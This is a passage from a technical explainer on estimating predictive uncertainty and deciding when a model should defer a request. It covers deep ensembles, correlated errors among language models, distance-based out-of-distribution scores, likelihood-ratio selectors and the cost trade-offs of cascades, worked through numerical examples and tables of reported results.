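*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) argued for this method, including as a way to make predictions less confident on inputs from a different dataset. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with temperature scaling, dropout and several other methods. On corrupted images, the ensembles were the most accurate, and they were also the best calibrated when the corruption was severe. Doubling the width of a single network brought no improvement at medium or high severity, so the ensembles' larger size did not explain their advantage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

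In a test on text, classifiers trained on ten discussion topics were given posts on ten others. Only the ensembles were consistently less certain about the new topics. But every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, and ensembles were not always best. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, the best method was one that learns a range of plausible values for each weight, although it was the least accurate on ordinary digits.

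### Three models that fail together

Averaging helps only when the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 20% of the time, and the system accepts only unanimous answers. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.8% of questions (0.2³) and all three are right on 51.2% (0.8³). Unanimous answers are then wrong about 1.5% of the time (0.8/52).

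Now suppose all three models fail together on 15% of questions. On the other 85%, each is independently wrong 5.9% of the time, which keeps each model's total error rate at 20%.

| | Independent errors | Shared failures on 15% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 70.9% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| Models disagree, so the system defers | 48.0% | 14.1% |
| Error rate of unanimous answers | 1.5% | 17.5% |

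When models make the same mistakes, their unanimous answers are hardly safer than one model's answers. Adding models of the same kind makes this worse. With ten, unanimous answers would be wrong 24% of the time, because a single slip breaks agreement on questions that most of them get right, while the shared mistakes stay unanimous.

A shift can also make agreement misleading. If a new domain raised the shared failures from 15% to 40% of questions, the three models would agree on 90% of questions instead of 86%, and 44% of their unanimous answers would be wrong. An operator would see coverage rise slightly, as in the invented service's new domain with inflated scores.

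Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Checking for disagreement would therefore catch only 40% of these double errors, instead of 67%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same developer, or of similar size, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

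These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. They don't show how often both models are wrong, which is the 15% in the example. An engineer has to measure this joint failure rate on labelled examples, preferably from a held-out group that resembles the expected shift.

Shared errors can limit the accuracy of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the Colombian legal system and found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. If the 15 models had each been right 75% of the time with independent errors, a majority would have chosen the right answer about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence of knowledge across the group, because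 15 random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

Which models are in the ensemble therefore matters as much as how many there are. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that choosing the most accurate models is best when their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model from another family can add more. Beyond some point, adding models can't remove the remaining uncertainty, which comes from questions that are hard for all of them.

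Even so, a second model can catch some errors that repeated sampling misses because the first model makes them every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares how similar a model's answers are to one another with how similar they are to other models' answers. If the similarities are 0.95 and 0.55, the method adds the difference, 0.40, to the uncertainty estimated from repeated sampling. In tests with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks requiring long answers, abstaining based on the combined score worked better than abstaining based on repeated sampling alone.

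*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a check that takes less compute. A second model processes the first model's answer without generating its own, and the score is how improbable each word is under the second model. Requests with high scores go to the second model. The method fails when the second model would have made the same mistake, because the wrong answer will then get a low score.

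### Distance from familiar data

Measuring unfamiliarity needs no second model. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and an engineer can record where the training examples' features lie. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new input is from their centre, relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 and another by 4, and the two are unrelated. An input that differs from the centre by 3 on the first feature and by 4 on the second has a squared distance of

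(3/1)² + (4/4)² = 10

Nine tenths of this comes from the first feature, where a difference of 3 is unusual.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to generated text. They trained a summarization model on BBC articles and gave it other news, Reddit stories and dialogues. For some CNN articles, the model's whole summary was "All images are copyrighted". The model's output probability was a poor warning of unfamiliar input. It was slightly higher on average for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC ones, and it distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance.

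Their distance score is the distance from a summary's features to those of the training summaries, minus the distance to those of summaries the model wrote for ordinary web text. The subtraction discounts whatever makes a text unusual in general. This score raised the AUROC for the same comparison to 0.96. But detecting a new source is easier than predicting a bad summary, so they also asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the ratings, where 1 means they put the summaries in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

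| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Distance | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Both, added as percentile ranks | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Distance barely distinguished good summaries of BBC articles from bad ones, but it was good at separating datasets the model handled well from those it handled badly. Output probability had the opposite strengths and weaknesses, and its correlation with the ratings fell to 0.07 on one of the dialogue datasets. Adding the two scores gave the best overall result, but with a correlation of 0.42, the combined score still ranked many summaries in the wrong order.

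### Why deferring everything unfamiliar is too cautious

An engineer could instead use distance as a gate that defers any request beyond some limit, however confident the model is. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds a gate of this kind into the last layer of a classifier. The probability of class i becomes

pᵢ = (2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σ (2 + q)^(d·zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw output for class i, and q is the number of training examples in a row, starting with the nearest, that the model classified correctly with the same label as its current answer. The value d falls from 1 towards 0 as the input moves away from the training data. With two classes, raw outputs of 3 and 0, and q = 8, the confidence is 0.97 at d = 0.5 and 0.67 at d = 0.1. If the input is farther from the training data than any labelled example, d is 0 and the confidence is 0.5, so the input is deferred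 at any useful threshold.

The gate works well if the model nearly always fails on unfamiliar inputs, but models often answer them correctly, as BERT did in Kamath and colleagues' tests. To see the drawback of ignoring these correct answers, suppose that in the invented service a perfect gate sends every request from a new domain to the large model, and that this domain supplies half the traffic.

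| Policy | Selective risk | Cost per request | Accuracy of the whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, scores too high on the new domain | 21% | 4.5 | 80% |
| No gate, scores too low on the new domain | 7% | 12 | 89% |
| Perfect gate, either domain | 7% | 13 | 88% |
| Large model for every request | – | 20 | 89% |

The gate prevents the most dangerous failure, at almost three times the cost. In the other domain, it raises the cost and slightly lowers accuracy, because the small model was right on 95% of the few answers the gate takes from it, while the large model is right on only 85%. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of domain to expect can use the gate as insurance until an audit provides labels.

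A score that is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs can be worse at deciding which outputs to defer. Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the training domain from web text, and it separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. A gate using it would have deferred nearly all the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Their combined score deferred none of these articles until it had discarded about 30% of all the summaries, mostly poor summaries of dialogues and Reddit stories. In a translation test, legal texts from a separate collection were among the best translated, and the distance score did not flag them as unfamiliar, perhaps because they shared much of their vocabulary with the training data.

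### Comparing new inputs with past mistakes

Deferral needs to know whether an input resembles those the model gets right or those it gets wrong, and distance from the training data as a whole doesn't answer that. Heng and Soh start from a statistical test between the two possibilities. Let p_c(x) be how common input x is among the inputs the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) how common it is among those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from 1933, the best score is the likelihood ratio

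s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

Suppose a rule accepts a group of inputs containing 1% of all right answers and 0.5% of all wrong ones, but defers another group containing 1% of the right answers and 0.2% of the wrong ones. Swapping the groups keeps the number of accepted right answers the same and reduces the number of accepted wrong ones. A rule that no such swap can improve must therefore accept inputs in order of the ratio of their share of right answers to their share of wrong ones, highest first.

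If q(x) is the chance that the answer to x is right and π is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = s(x) · π / (1 − π)

The ratio therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the chance of being right, which is the order Chow's rule uses. If a shift changes only how common each input is, q(x) stays the same and so does the best order. The ratio is hard to estimate where the engineer has few or no examples.

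Heng and Soh's two distance-based selectors estimate it from labelled training examples, which they divide into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. Δ-MDS computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre in each group and subtracts one from the other. It is optimal if the features in each group follow a bell-shaped distribution. Δ-KNN makes no such assumption but needs many examples. Its score is

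average log distance to the nearest mistakes − average log distance to the nearest right answers

with 25 to 50 neighbours from each group. An input at a distance of 2 from past right answers and 6 from past mistakes scores ln 6 − ln 2 = 1.10. With the distances reversed it scores −1.10. An input far from everything, at distances of 40 and 42, scores 0.05, so being far away is not enough to put it at the bottom.

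The full method adds a multiple of the logit margin, the top class's lead over the runner-up in the raw outputs. Changing the temperature divides every margin by the same number, so it never changes how the margin ranks inputs, though it can change how the highest probability ranks them. Heng and Soh tested image classifiers on mixtures of ordinary ImageNet photographs with newly collected photographs, sketches and corrupted images. They also tested a classifier of Amazon reviews. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. The image columns average four test sets, one of which is ordinary ImageNet alone.

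| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 | Amazon reviews, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.479 | 0.264 | 0.226 | 0.401 |
| Logit margin | 0.239 | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.410 |
| Mahalanobis distance to training data | 0.619 | 0.284 | 0.977 | 0.750 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.263 | 0.180 | 0.380 | 0.422 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.235 | 0.188 | 0.521 | 0.412 |
| Δ-MDS and margin | 0.193 | 0.157 | 0.195 | 0.401 |
| Δ-KNN and margin | 0.187 | 0.166 | 0.202 | 0.394 |

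Plain distance did worst in every column, and on ResNet-50 it ranked answers almost at random. Taking past mistakes into account helped a lot, but on ResNet-50 both distance selectors still did worse than the margin. The combinations did best on all three image models, though only slightly better than the margin on ResNet-50. On Amazon reviews, combining Δ-MDS with the highest probability gave the best result, 0.387, barely better than the probability alone.

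Switching to a better classifier helped more than switching scores. Before rescaling to remove the effect of accuracy, CLIP's best combination had an average area of 0.064, while EVA had 0.054 using only its highest probability. Heng and Soh's own comparison, 0.050 for CLIP against 0.039 for EVA, averages over different test sets for the two models.

Distance is more useful when the shift brings new classes, since every answer about an object from a new class is wrong. On four such mixtures, EVA's plain Mahalanobis distance had an average area of 0.066, slightly better than the margin's 0.068. On the earlier mixtures, where the classes stayed the same, it did worse than the margin, with 0.056 against 0.041.

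All of these results measure ranking, so they don't show whether a threshold set on ordinary photographs would hold on sketches. Heng and Soh also leave generative language models to future work.

### Combining confidence and distance under a risk limit

A combined score can also make it harder to set a threshold with a guarantee. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five scores for a ResNet-18 that was right on 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images, with no distribution shift. The distance score measured how far an image lay from the centre of its predicted class, using only correctly classified examples. A small logistic regression combined this score with the others. Entropy, another measure of doubt based on the output probabilities, is high when they are spread over several classes.

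| Score | AUROC for errors | Wrong answers among the 5,000 most trusted | Coverage at a 5% risk limit, 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | none | none | 62.0% |
| Highest probability, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Adding the distance score made the ranking worse, especially among the most trusted answers. Gogulapati suggested that the confident answers have nearly identical probabilities, so a noisy distance term can easily reorder them, but did not test this. Another possible reason is that the distance score, unlike Heng and Soh's selectors, did not use past mistakes.

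The failures with 250 labels follow from the size of the search. Gogulapati divided the 5% chance of an unlucky calibration set among 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of labels. At that level, a threshold needs at least 171 accepted answers to pass a 5% risk limit, even if none is wrong, compared with 59 for a single test. That is 68% of the 250 labels. At 70% coverage on the test images, accepted answers were wrong 0.6% of the time with entropy, 1.6% with all three signals and 2.2% with distance. Ranking the answers slightly worse was therefore enough to make the system defer everything.

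The result comes from one dataset, one training run and a simple distance score, so it is not evidence that distance fails under shift. Still, it shows that engineers should test the combination against plain confidence before using labels on it.

### Running costs and the saving from deferral

In the invented service, deferral saves 15 of the large model's 20 units per request. The table uses the same 20% deferral rate and adds each method's cost.

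| Method | Extra cost per request | Total cost | Saving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability or logit margin | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Distance computed from the small model's features | about 0.03 | 5 | 15 |
| The large model reads every answer, at a fifth of its normal cost | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| Ensemble of five small models | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| Five small models, five answers each | 24 | 29 | none |

The distance figure comes from Gogulapati's timings, in which the combined score added 0.008 milliseconds to a 0.268-millisecond run of the network. Searching a large store of neighbours would take longer. Distance is more demanding in labels, since Gogulapati used 1,000 images to find the class centres and another 1,000 to fit the combination. Heng and Soh needed fewer. With about one labelled ImageNet photograph per class, Δ-KNN combined with the margin ranked CLIP's answers as well as the margin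 alone did, and with about ten per class it ranked them slightly better.

An ensemble can make up for its added cost by deferring less often at the same selective risk. Running five small models instead of one adds 4 units per request. If the fallback is a 20-unit model, the ensemble must cut the deferral rate by 4/20 = 20 percentage points to break even, which in the invented service means never deferring. If the fallback is a person who costs 1,000 units per request, a cut of 0.4 points is enough. Ensembles are therefore much less suited to cascades between two language models of similar price than to systems such as the thyroid classifier, which ran five small networks to decide when to call a radiologist.
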